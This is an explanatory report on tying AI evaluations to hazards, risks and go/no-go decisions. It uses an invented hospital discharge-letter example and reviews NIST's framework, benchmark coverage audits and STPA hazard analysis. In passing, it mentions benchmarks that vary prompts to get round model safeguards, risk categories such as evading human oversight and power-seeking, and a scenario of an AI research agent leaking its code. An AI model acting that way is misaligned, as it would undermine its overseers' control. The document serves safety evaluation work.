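# Linking AI test cases to operational risks and to the decisions they inform

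## What does it mean to link an AI test to a risk and a decision?

An AI evaluation is a planned set of tests of an AI system, together with the interpretation of their results. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, and hospitals, banks and armed forces evaluate products before using them. The unit of an evaluation is the test case, which specifies an input or situation, the conditions under which testers run it, and the criterion by which they judge the result. A benchmark is a fixed, reusable set of test cases with a common score, which people use to compare models. The system under test is whatever the testers run. It can be a model alone or a model with its tools, data, safeguards and users, so two teams can report on the same product after testing quite different things.

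Harm is damage to people, property, an organisation or society. A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions of use. For example, a wet floor is a hazard, and a broken hip is the harm it can lead to. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A safeguard is a measure that prevents a hazard, detects it or limits its harm, and residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

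A decision rule links a test to a decision. It specifies which action follows from which result, and someone writes it down before testing starts. The threshold is the value at which the action changes. A fully linked test connects a harm to an action through a hazard scenario, construct, test case, result and decision rule, in that order. The hazard scenario describes how a cause leads through the hazard to the harm in a named setting. The construct is the property the testers want to measure, and the score stands for it.

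### An invented example: the discharge letter

The hospital, the product and the numbers in this example are invented. A hospital is considering an assistant that reads a patient's record and drafts the discharge letter. A ward doctor reads, corrects and signs the draft, and the patient's family doctor prescribes from the signed letter. The harm the hospital fears is a patient taking a dangerous dose at home. The hazard is a wrong dose in the draft that the signing doctor does not notice.

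A scenario gives the hazard a cause and a setting. For example, on the last day of a patient's stay, the ward team halves the dose of a blood thinner. The admission note still shows the old dose, and the assistant copies it into the discharge letter. The doctor, who has nine more letters to sign before the shift ends, skims the medication list and signs. The family doctor renews the old dose, and two weeks later the patient returns with a bleed.

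Once someone has written out the scenario, it is fairly clear that the test should measure undetected dose errors, meaning wrong doses that are still in the draft when the doctor signs it. The accuracy of the drafts is only part of this, since a wrong dose that the doctor corrects hurts nobody. The system under test therefore has to include the doctor.

For the test, the hospital collects past records in which a dose changed during the last two days of the patient's stay. The assistant drafts a letter from each record. Ward doctors who did not treat these patients review and sign the drafts in the usual software and at the usual pace, without being told that the test is about doses. A pharmacist then compares every signed letter with the final prescription chart. Each record is one test case, which fails if the signed letter contains a wrong dose that the pharmacist rates as dangerous. Doctors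 who know they are in a trial will probably read more carefully than they do on an ordinary evening, so the hospital should treat the result as a best case.

The result that matters is the share of signed letters with a dangerous wrong dose. Doctors make this mistake without any assistant, too. Suppose an earlier audit of letters that doctors wrote themselves, for similar patients, found it in 2 of every 100. Before anyone sees a result, the medical director writes down the rule:

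- Pilot: if at most 2 in 100 of the assisted letters fail, two wards use the assistant while a pharmacist checks the letters.
- Restrict: if more fail, but the wrong doses all sit in the medication list, the assistant drafts only the narrative part and the prescribing system fills in the list.
- Reject: if more fail and wrong doses turn up in the narrative as well, cutting out the list would not remove the hazard, and the hospital does not buy.

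Calculating how many letters the hospital needs to distinguish a rate of 2 in 100 from 4 in 100 is a separate step. Even without that calculation, everyone involved knows what the test is for and how a bad result would affect the vendor. If the hospital leaves out any link, it loses something specific.

| Missing link | What the hospital loses |
|---|---|
| Harm | Any way to rank failures: a misspelt street name counts the same as a doubled dose |
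| Hazard scenario | The right records: testers use whatever is at hand, and few of those patients had a late change of dose |
| Construct | The meaning of the score, which may reflect how well the drafts read, or how accurate they were before a doctor saw them |
| Test case | A way to settle the argument: the worry about doses stays an opinion |
| Result | A figure to hold against the audit: the hospital has only somebody's word that the trial went well |
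| Decision rule | Protection against hindsight: at 3 in 100, supporters of the purchase call the result good and opponents call it bad |
| Action | The point of testing: the assistant goes live on the date in the contract whatever the pharmacist found |

A missing decision rule is probably the easiest gap to overlook, because a test can be well designed, carefully run and fully written up without one.

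Suppose the vendor's brochure reports a score of 95% on a benchmark of medical examination questions. The benchmark tested the bare model, and the construct was medical knowledge. In the scenario, a model that knew the whole pharmacopoeia could still copy the wrong dose from the record, because the old and new doses are both ordinary for that drug. A perfect score is therefore compatible with any rate of undetected dose errors. No doctor took part in the benchmark either, so the hospital learns nothing about which errors a doctor would miss. The hospital's staff also don't know what they would have done differently if the score had been 85%.

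The benchmark could inform a smaller decision. A hospital choosing among twelve products might drop every one that scores below a cut-off before using doctors' time on a trial. This crude decision rule works only if the hospital sets the cut-off in advance and doesn't treat the shortlist as a finding about safety.

### Where the idea comes from

The term "hazard" comes from safety engineering. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper from the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) criticizes writers on AI for using "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the words have distinct meanings in the fields they came from. She also distinguishes between a system being safe and doing what its designers wanted. A system can meet its specification and still hurt someone, so engineers have to derive safety requirements from the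 possible harms as well as from the system's purpose. The discharge assistant could write fluent, complete letters on time, which is all its specification required, and still list the old dose of the blood thinner.

Khlaaf's main objection to AI audits is that most of them examine general properties of a system without stating the conditions in which it will operate. Without those conditions, the risk of a general-purpose model is intractable to assess because the model has so many possible applications. Her remedy is the operational design domain, which engineers use in automated driving to describe the specific conditions in which they designed a vehicle to behave properly. She also warns against applying hardware reliability calculations to AI. Electronic parts fail at random, and engineers can measure a mean time between failures, whereas software failures are systematic, meaning each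 has a definite cause that goes away only when someone changes the design or something else about how the system was made. On that view, a failure rate is of little use to the hospital unless it also knows which circumstances produce the failures, which is a good reason to build the test around late dose changes. Khlaaf recommends MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, as a starting point for AI.

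The practice of tying tests to decisions also has military roots. The US Air Force brought its testing under a single organisation in 1951, partly to reduce the rate of aircraft mishaps. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes Air Force testing as collecting data, and evaluation as comparing expected with actual performance to support a decision. The programme office writes a master plan that contains thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision milestones. Developmental testing checks whether the aircraft meets its technical specifications. Operational testing checks whether representative crews can accomplish the mission with it in realistic conditions. An aircraft that passes operational testing may enter service, and one that fails goes back to developmental testing. In these terms, the medical benchmark is at best part of developmental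 testing, and the trial with ward doctors is the operational test.

The same National Academies committee thought that the scheme carries over badly to AI. Processes that cleanly separate the two kinds of testing had worked for most weapon systems for 70 years, but they fail for AI because models need retraining and retesting as conditions change. The committee treated it as certain that deployed models would encounter situations absent from their training data, and it found that the Air Force did not yet have a standard, repeatable process for integrating and testing AI. A result of 2 in 100 therefore holds only for one version of the assistant on one kind of ward, and the decision rule should state which changes require the hospital to test again.

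### The NIST framework

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary framework for organisations in any sector. It divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern concerns an organisation's policies, roles and culture, while the other three can be applied to a particular system.

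Under Map, the organisation establishes context by recording what the system is for, who will use it and where, how much risk the organisation is ready to bear, and how likely and how large each identified impact is. It should then know enough to make an initial go/no-go decision about designing, developing or deploying the system. In the example, the hospital would write the blood-thinner scenario at this stage, and might conclude that its letters are not worth automating.

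In Measure, the organisation chooses metrics for the risks identified in Map, starting with the most significant. It tests the system before deployment and regularly afterwards, and shows how the system performs in conditions similar to those of its intended use. NIST notes that systems which augment or replace human work need a baseline for comparison, which the audit provides in the example. It also cautions that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation.

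Under Manage, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed. It responds to the high-priority risks by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting them, then documents the residual risk for those who will acquire or use the system.

One item under Measure is that an organisation should document the risks it will not or cannot measure. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the Playbook of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, adds that the organisation should explain why. Without this record, a reader of the test report cannot tell whether the testers examined a risk and found it small or never examined it. According to the framework, being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. For instance, the hospital might worry that doctors who sign drafts for two years will lose the habit of checking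 doses. No trial before purchase can measure that, but the hospital can record the risk and the reason it was not measured, and repeat the dose test after a year.

A risk on that list still counts in the decision. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, reviews the suggested actions. One is to document how often hard-to-measure risks occur and how severe they are, and to use this in go/no-go decisions about later versions of the system. Another is to document how the measurement setting differs from where the system is deployed.

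The framework leaves the threshold open. NIST says that it does not prescribe risk tolerance, and it leaves the choice of metrics and threshold values to human judgment. It could hardly do otherwise in a framework for so many kinds of organisation. The closest thing to a decision rule is a suggestion in NIST's Playbook that organisations define acceptable limits for performance and say how they will correct course when a system goes beyond them. But the Playbook is, in NIST's words, "neither a checklist nor set of steps", and organisations may use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. A hospital could therefore follow much of the framework in good faith and still have no agreement on what its measurements imply for a purchasing decision.

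NIST is also revising the text, according to a notice on the online edition of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST has been adding guidance for particular uses as well. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a profile for generative AI from July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure from April 2026.

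### Tests without a decision

Many good tests are not tied to a decision. A researcher studying whether language models prefer older information to newer when the two conflict needs a construct and sound test cases, but no threshold. Exploratory testing requires even less. Someone who spends a week trying to make the discharge assistant misbehave cannot set a pass mark for failures that nobody has imagined yet, but may well find the hazard scenario for next month's trial.

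Comparing models is also a legitimate purpose for a test, and fixed benchmarks suit it. Automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, let testers handle many results and treat different models alike, according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of AI institutes. In AI 800-2, its draft guidance on such benchmarks, NIST acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation but considers them particularly useful to organisations short of time or expertise. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft puts defining the objective first, in the same stage as choosing the benchmark.

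A laboratory can publish a score to show progress over its previous model, and a hospital can then file it as evidence of safety when buying the system, even though nobody has added a scenario, a doctor or a threshold. Testing in more realistic conditions supplies some of what is missing. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that NIST's ARIA programme combines expert annotation with feedback from human testers to assess how systems perform across varied real-world conditions, whereas existing frameworks often emphasise benchmark scores or accuracy. A hospital that used such a result would still have to decide for itself how many wrong doses are too many.

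## How well do today's AI benchmarks connect to real risks?

Today's AI benchmarks connect only loosely to real risks. Researchers who audited many benchmarks found that the questions concentrate on a few familiar problems, and that the scores seldom reflect how bad a failure would be. Many people who build products on AI models seem to know this. In interviews, they describe using benchmarks to narrow a list of candidate models, then testing the product some other way.

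### Which risks the questions cover

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They searched preprints and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for papers that combined "benchmark" with words such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". They coded the benchmarks in batches until no new patterns appeared, after about 160, and then coded 50 more to confirm this. Two authors first practised on ten items to settle the definitions. The whole team then divided the work, and a second author checked each coding.

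The team classified the benchmarks using the Rumsfeld matrix, which sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only risks that people already know and understand, with inputs chosen in advance. A typical example is a fixed list of prompts that tend to make a model produce insults. Another 33 search for new examples of a known kind of problem, for instance by automatically varying prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards. Five test for a problem that specialists understand but safety testers tend to overlook, such as the drop in performance when a model meets data unlike its training data. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had predicted.

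The 81% is less serious than it sounds, because a purchasing decision needs tests of known hazards. The hospital's trial of discharge letters would fall into the same group, since the hospital knows the hazard and picks the records beforehand. It matters more whether benchmark makers say which risks they left out. They do so for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks, and the other 138 lack the record of unmeasured risks that NIST asks for.

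Even among known risks, the best-known benchmarks cover a narrow range. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the risk categories in the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Code lists 13 capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and nine propensities (things a model tends to do), such as making up facts. MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, supplied 115,700 of the benchmark questions, and BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, supplied 58,492. The researchers used a language model to label each question with every category it tests.

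| Category in the Code of Practice | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Pursuing goals harmfully or seeking power | 15 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
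| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The rows with the most questions cover their risks less well than the counts suggest. The labelling counts a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, so ordinary exam questions from MMLU make up most of the first row. One benchmark, BBQ, accounts for 96% of the questions about bias. The 813 questions under "misalignment with human intent" mostly ask about ethical theories, so a model that can explain those theories scores well.

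Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories into four large risks. Harmful manipulation had 88% coverage, against 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for cyberattacks and 0.4% for loss of control. The grouping is their own, as the Code doesn't specify which capabilities lead to which risk. The 88% also depends heavily on counting every question about hallucination or bias as one about manipulation. Only the 642 questions in the table, about 0.3% of the total, concern manipulation itself, and by that count manipulation would be a neglected risk too.

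Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the questions. The researchers chose it from three models because it agreed best with expert labels on a sample of 597 questions. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. These scores are good evidence that the labels are reliable for common categories, but they provide almost no evidence about rare ones. If only 17 of nearly 195,000 questions concern weapons of mass destruction, the sample probably contains none of them, so it can't show how often Gemini overlooks such questions. Still, only enormous labeling errors could hide substantial coverage of the categories that appear empty, and exam questions are unlikely to test whether a model can escape oversight.

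The choice of benchmarks is a bigger weakness. Prandi and colleagues listed 23 benchmarks that appear in the public reports of five large developers, sampled five of them, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. They excluded coding and mathematics benchmarks as having little direct relevance to safety. SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software, is on their list but not in their sample, though it surely has some bearing on automated AI research. They also list OpenAI and Anthropic as using tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but included none of these in the sample. Some of the gaps in the table are therefore due to the selection of benchmarks.

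Public benchmarks are also a poor guide to what developers test in private. The paper acknowledges that companies commission specialised and often confidential evaluations from outside groups such as METR and Apollo, but objects, reasonably, that confidential tests are not part of any standardised public accountability. Its count of public questions shows that an outsider who reads only the scores on these six benchmarks learns next to nothing about the gravest risks in the Code. That doesn't support the paper's claim that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities, because the count leaves out the confidential tests.

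### What a score implies about harm

A benchmark can cover the right risk without showing how much harm a given score implies. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of cases that pass or fail. The hospital's trial also uses a pass rate, which works because a pharmacist has already decided which wrong doses are dangerous. Without that step, a pass rate counts a rude remark the same as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those cite earlier research, industry standards or policies on the use of AI to justify the levels. In the other 22, the levels rest on the makers' own judgment or on labels from a language model, or the makers give no reason for them.

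The paper describes its counts as indicative trends because hand-coding involves judgment. Even if a few benchmarks were misclassified, the practice counted in the last figure (14 of 210) would still be uncommon.

Toxicity scores are an example of benchmark results that are hard to interpret. Software usually produces them by rating how offensive each text is. If a model's average falls from 0.48 to 0.23, we can't conclude that users now suffer half the harm, because nobody has tied these scores to amounts of harm in the way that physicists tied the temperature scale to the freezing point of water. Suppose a model often swears mildly and occasionally makes threats. A developer who removed only the swearing could halve the average without helping the people whom the threats frighten. Removing only the threats might barely change the average, even though it would eliminate most of the harm.

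Counting failures is safer than averaging a score. Within one category of request, halving the failure rate should halve the number of harmful answers, provided that users keep asking the same things. Yu and colleagues propose weighting failure rates by how often users make each kind of request. But harm may not be proportional to the number of harmful answers. Twice as many failures on requests about extremism could do far more than twice the damage, because some harms spread from person to person.

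Most benchmarks are not tied to any outside standard. Only 79 of the 210 in the review (38%) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. The review singles out MEDFAIR as an exception because this medical benchmark relates its fairness scores to established measures of clinical performance. Most benchmarks also leave out the conditions in which people use a model at work, and 143 test only a single exchange with no follow-up questions.

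A score can also mislead people through defects in the benchmark itself. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, went through 26 popular benchmarks and collected 57 ways in which one might give its user faulty information for a decision, along with 196 possible remedies. They sorted the failures under five headings:

- Comprehensiveness: the questions cover too little of the task that the benchmark claims to test.
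- Intelligibility: users misread what the score means.
- Consistency: the score varies for reasons that have nothing to do with the model.
- Correctness: the score is biased, for example because a language model wrote the questions and similar models find them easier.
- Longevity: the score loses its meaning over time, typically because developers train on the questions.

Their scoring scheme, BenchRisk, calculates the risk from each failure by multiplying its severity by its likelihood. Every failure starts with a likelihood of 1, the worst case, and remedies reduce the risk. For example, model developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like and tune their model to it. The team gives this failure a severity of 0.8, so the initial risk is 0.8. If the benchmark's makers restrict who can run it and when, the likelihood drops by 70%, the risk falls to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the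 benchmark gains the difference, 0.56. The scheme adds up these gains under each heading and rescales them from 0 (nothing mitigated) to 100 (every known failure dealt with).

All 26 benchmarks had at least one serious weakness. They scored worst on longevity, where 24 scored 28 or less and six scored zero. Academics publish their questions so that others can check the work, but this also lets developers train on them. The makers of 16 benchmarks had done nothing to address the problem of defining a task more broadly than the benchmark could cover. MMLU averaged 40 across the five headings. The highest average, 74, went to AILuminate, a safety benchmark whose makers intend it for business decisions and keep its grading software private.

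AILuminate shares an author with BenchRisk, which is a reason for caution about its first place in BenchRisk's ranking. The severities and the strength of each remedy are expert guesses. When five members of the BenchRisk team scored BBQ separately, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 remedies, and the kappa was 0.53, which indicates moderate agreement. The low longevity scores are easier to believe than the exact ranking, since anyone can check whether a benchmark's questions are public. A high BenchRisk score means that a benchmark's makers have taken precautions against known defects. A hospital can't use it to determine whether the benchmark is relevant to dosing errors, or what score on the benchmark would be good enough.

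### What practitioners do with the scores

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about whether benchmarks inform their decisions. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. Researchers often treated a better score as a goal in itself, and one said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy roles needed to know whether a model was good enough for a particular job, which a ranking can't show.

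Benchmarks were more useful for rejecting models than for approving them. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could finish a project. But a software developer said he had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product on the basis of a benchmark. The researchers found their interviewees partly through personal contacts and social media, so the interviews don't show which experience is more common.

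Interviewees complained most often that tests differ too much from real use. A doctoral student who worked on medical benchmarks had found that multiple-choice questions poorly reflect how models perform in the clinic. Several interviewees were building their own tests. The most satisfied users were in speech recognition, where the standard score, the share of words the system gets wrong, is almost exactly what customers care about.

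Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed another 19 practitioners, all working on products that use language models (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Seven consulted leaderboards or benchmarks when choosing a model. None ran a full suite such as MMLU to evaluate the finished product, and one described such benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Instead, 17 collected user feedback, 15 worked with subject experts, and 12 began by trying the product to see whether it felt right.

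Testing the real product did not always lead to a decision either. The gap in the paper's title is between having results and knowing what to do about them. Teams could see that an answer was wrong but not whether the fault lay in the instructions to the model, the documents the system had retrieved, or the model itself. The hospital's decision rule avoids part of this problem by asking where in the letter the wrong doses appear, since the remedy depends on the location. Only one of the 19 described anything like the full chain. He lists the outcomes he wants to avoid, works out the hazards, turns them into requirements, and ties each test to a requirement, so that a failed test shows what needs fixing. Larger companies may not do much better. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study of teams at Microsoft, with 332 survey responses, in which 46.5% reported choosing their metrics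 ad hoc.

The newest evidence comes from the City of Amsterdam, where Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, interviewed 18 people, from data scientists to policymakers, about how they choose language models. Most could not connect a benchmark score to their own use, and even technical staff didn't know what MMLU was. They also said raw scores would tempt them to pick the top-ranked model, even if a lower-ranked one would do the job equally well and better suit the city's other values. Without an agreed threshold for a good enough score, people default to choosing by rank.

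All three interview studies are small and rely on what people say they do, but their agreement across different kinds of organisation gives their findings some support.

### Benchmarks as a way to screen models

General benchmarks are useful because they are cheap and put every model through the same test. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Sayed and Schuldt (2025) value leaderboards as a consistent framework for comparing models, and an academic told Hardy and colleagues that his job would be impossible without benchmarks. Amsterdam used benchmarks to compare more than 30 models, even after hearing that its staff could not interpret the scores. To keep the cost down, the city tested factual accuracy with samples of 100 questions from each large benchmark. It converted the results for accuracy and honesty into ratings from one to five, and listed them alongside bias, energy use and price. No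 city could run a proper trial with civil servants for 30 models, so without a rough screen Amsterdam probably could not have compared them at all.

Benchmarks can rule out unsuitable models when the score tracks something the job requires. A model that fails simple questions in Dutch is unlikely to write a decent letter to a Dutch citizen, so nobody needs a trial to reject it. Benchmarks are much less useful for screening on safety, because a more capable model can also be more dangerous. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 beats GPT-2 on knowledge and coherence, yet could help somebody design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not. A model that is strong in one respect may also be weak in another. Samson and colleagues found that models which answer more questions correctly are not necessarily better at admitting what they don't know. A hospital that shortlists on medical knowledge might keep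 a model that never points out that two doses in the record conflict.

Public benchmark scores also become less comparable as developers train on published questions. They can therefore be least reliable for the newest models, which buyers most want to compare.

A faulty screening test does little harm if the hospital then tests the shortlisted products in a trial with ward doctors, because a product that has memorised the exam will waste some of the doctors' time and then fail the trial. The faulty test can do far more harm if the hospital buys straight from the shortlist.

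## How do evaluators find the hazards that deserve a test?

The hospital's trial would catch wrong doses because somebody had already thought of them. If nobody thinks of a hazard, nobody writes a test case for it, and a product can pass every test with the hazard still there. Evaluators therefore need a way to search for hazards before they write tests. Engineers have used such methods on aircraft and nuclear plants for decades, and several research groups have now tried them on AI.

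### Operating conditions

Evaluators start with a description of how people will use the system, because the same fault can be harmless in one setting and fatal in another. The hospital might write that doctors on two adult wards use the assistant to draft discharge letters, and that it reads the admission note, the daily notes and the prescription chart. It might add that the assistant cannot send anything itself and that nobody uses it for children or for patients who are moving to another hospital. Even this short description suggests hazards. The assistant will sometimes read an admission note and a prescription chart that disagree. If a children's ward starts using it, it will draft letters with doses that depend on body weight, a task nobody has tested it on.

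Such a description is the assistant's operational design domain, the idea Khlaaf borrows from automated driving. A shuttle bus's domain might be dry roads in daylight at up to 40 km/h. If it rains, a sensor can detect the rain and the bus can pull over. A product built on a language model can leave its domain mid-conversation, for example when a doctor asks the discharge assistant which dose to prescribe, and this is much harder to detect than rain.

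A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that it hardly has a domain it could operate outside. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses image generators that artists use for storyboards. The possible uses were open-ended, and a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard. The paper therefore limits the analysis to making and publishing a storyboard, where people control the prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish. A hospital that uses a model to write discharge letters can limit its analysis to that use. The developer of the underlying model would have to repeat the analysis for every use it can think of, or start from something other than use.

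### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards, grew out of the work of safety engineer Nancy Leveson. In the early 2000s, she proposed that accidents in complex systems often come from interactions between parts that each work as intended. Older methods tend to miss such accidents. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), for instance, a team lists how each part of a system or process can fail. The blood-thinner scenario could be missing from such a list, since the assistant copies the record accurately and the doctor signs as the rules allow. Leveson and John Thomas describe STPA in the *STPA Handbook* (2018).

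Analysts begin by listing losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept. For the assistant, these might include harm to a patient at home, a leak of confidential information, and beds that stay full because patients are waiting for letters. They then look for hazards that would lead to one of these losses under worst-case conditions. A signed letter with a wrong dose is a hazard even though an alert family doctor might spot the mistake, since the hospital can't count on that. Analysts also draw a boundary around what they can control. Rismani and colleagues give the example of roofers, who can fence off the roof they are repairing but not the one next door.

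*A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, from a radiotherapy department, lists four losses and 12 hazards, including treating the wrong patient and giving the wrong dose of radiation. It links each hazard to the losses it can cause. All 12 are linked to damage to the department's reputation, so that loss doesn't help decide which hazard to tackle first.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, a team or a piece of software. It gives commands to whatever it controls, receives feedback, and acts on its own picture of the situation, which may be wrong. In the hospital, managers set the staffing and the rules for signing. The doctor requests a draft from the assistant, corrects it and signs it, and the family doctor prescribes from the letter. The diagram shows that a feedback line is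 missing, because a family doctor who finds a wrong dose may phone the ward, but the people who maintain the assistant never hear about it.

The AI's place in the diagram isn't always obvious. One system that Rismani and colleagues studied was a Dutch tool that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. Officially the doctor decides, but if the hospital makes the tool mandatory, its alarms constrain what doctors do, and the analysts should draw it as a controller. The discharge assistant would move up the diagram in the same way if managers allowed doctors only two minutes per letter, because the assistant would then in effect determine what the letter contained, even though the doctor still signed it.

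For each command in the diagram, the analysts then consider four ways it could be unsafe. The last row of the table uses the doctor's review of the draft instead of the signing, because signing happens in an instant and can't last too long or end too soon.

| Type of unsafe control action | Discharge letter |
|---|---|
| Not given | The doctor doesn't sign before the patient goes home, and the family doctor renews the old prescription |
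| Given, and causes a hazard | The doctor signs a letter with the old dose |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The doctor signs a correct letter at noon, and the team halves the dose at three |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The doctor reads the first page and skips the medication list |

The hospital's trial would not detect the noon signature hazard, because its doctors review drafts based on complete past records, in which no dose can change after they sign. The hazard would remain even if the assistant got a perfect score. The hospital could add test cases in which the chart changes after the doctor signs, or it could have the software cancel a signature whenever the chart changes. With the second option, the hospital would only need to test that the cancellation works.

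Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. The doctor might believe that the assistant takes doses from the current chart, the draft might not show where a dose came from, or the doctor might have nine more letters to finish. Rismani and colleagues found most of the usual kinds of cause in their AI cases. They also found one they consider specific to AI, in which updates, retraining or wider use outpace the safeguards. For example, if the vendor releases a version that writes more fluently, doctors might check its drafts less carefully.

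Each scenario leads to a requirement, such as showing the source and date beside every dose. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes how every requirement can then be traced back to a hazard and a loss. A traceability matrix also needs the tests. Montes, a US Air Force major, criticised testers in the doctoral thesis *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (2015) for checking safety the way they check performance, by isolating components and measuring their reliability.

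### How STPA has worked in practice

*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024), a talk from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, was an early attempt to connect STPA with tests of language models. It considered a system that answers questions about military planning orders, which can exceed 100 pages. The loss to avoid was a planning decision based on faulty information. Schulker listed 17 unsafe control actions, covering the component that retrieves passages from the documents, the language model, the interface and the human user. Examples include the system failing to retrieve a relevant record and nobody checking the answers.

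Schulker then compared the 17 actions with the kinds of metrics that researchers had published. Some metrics had no bearing on the losses. For several security problems, such as letting unauthorised people in or revealing information the model was not supposed to share, he found nothing helpful in the research on language models. Those gaps date from January 2024 and may have narrowed since, but any evaluator with a list of unsafe actions can repeat the comparison in an afternoon. Charnetzki (2025) cites the talk as a source for a set of hazard scenarios for retrieval systems. In 2026 the institute's researchers were still extending the method in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*.

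Developers of the most capable models appear to search less systematically. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. He applied STPA to a published scenario in which an AI agent does research inside an AI company and might leak its code. He found technical, human and organisational causes that an earlier safety argument for the same scenario had not made explicit, though that argument was only a sketch. Mylius concedes that another systematic method might have found the same causes, so his study is better evidence for using a systematic method than for choosing STPA in particular.

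The strongest evidence for the method comes from aviation. In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024), Thomas and Van Houdt describe a project in which about 20 experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration, joined by others from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international bodies, applied STPA to real aircraft systems that other teams had already assessed with standard methods. The organisers then revealed problems that had been discovered in operation, which neither group had known about. The STPA users had found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked.

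The design was fair because the analysts could not work backwards from the known problems. But the lead author also co-wrote the handbook, and most of the project's conclusions come from surveys of the participants. Their belief that STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's faults more reliably deserves less weight, because the causes of its crashes were already public. Independent comparisons are more mixed. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites two studies of autonomous ships that rated STPA best at covering the important hazards, and one study of automatic brakes that found advantages and disadvantages in all four methods.

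A common objection to STPA is that it takes too much time and expertise. One of Rismani and colleagues' three cases took monthly meetings over eight months, and another took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Crombie (2025) reports 13 control structures for a single language-processing system, including one about whether staff record negative items in their reports at all. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend a facilitator with years of experience on large projects, and few AI teams could find one. But Mylius cites a pilot at Google that took two engineers five months of part-time work. Google judged that the defects they identified would probably have led to at least four major incidents that an earlier analysis could have prevented.

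Language models might reduce the labour, particularly in listing unsafe actions and loss scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats cost as the main obstacle to STPA and uses a language model to carry out the analysis, then applies STPA to that tool. The tool's hazards include unlogged model calls and emailing a report while errors remain unresolved. A hospital using such a tool would rely on one language model to find the hazards of another, and would need a person to check the list.

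### Asking the people affected

STPA begins with losses, so someone must first decide what counts as a loss. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a process for deciding this. A team interviews the people who will choose, use, oversee or be affected by a system, and reads the policies, process maps and incident logs. It groups what these people care about into constructs. It also writes down linking mechanisms, which are plausible ways the system's behaviour could affect what people do. A language model can summarise the documents, but the team usually has to talk to staff to learn about time pressure and unofficial workarounds.

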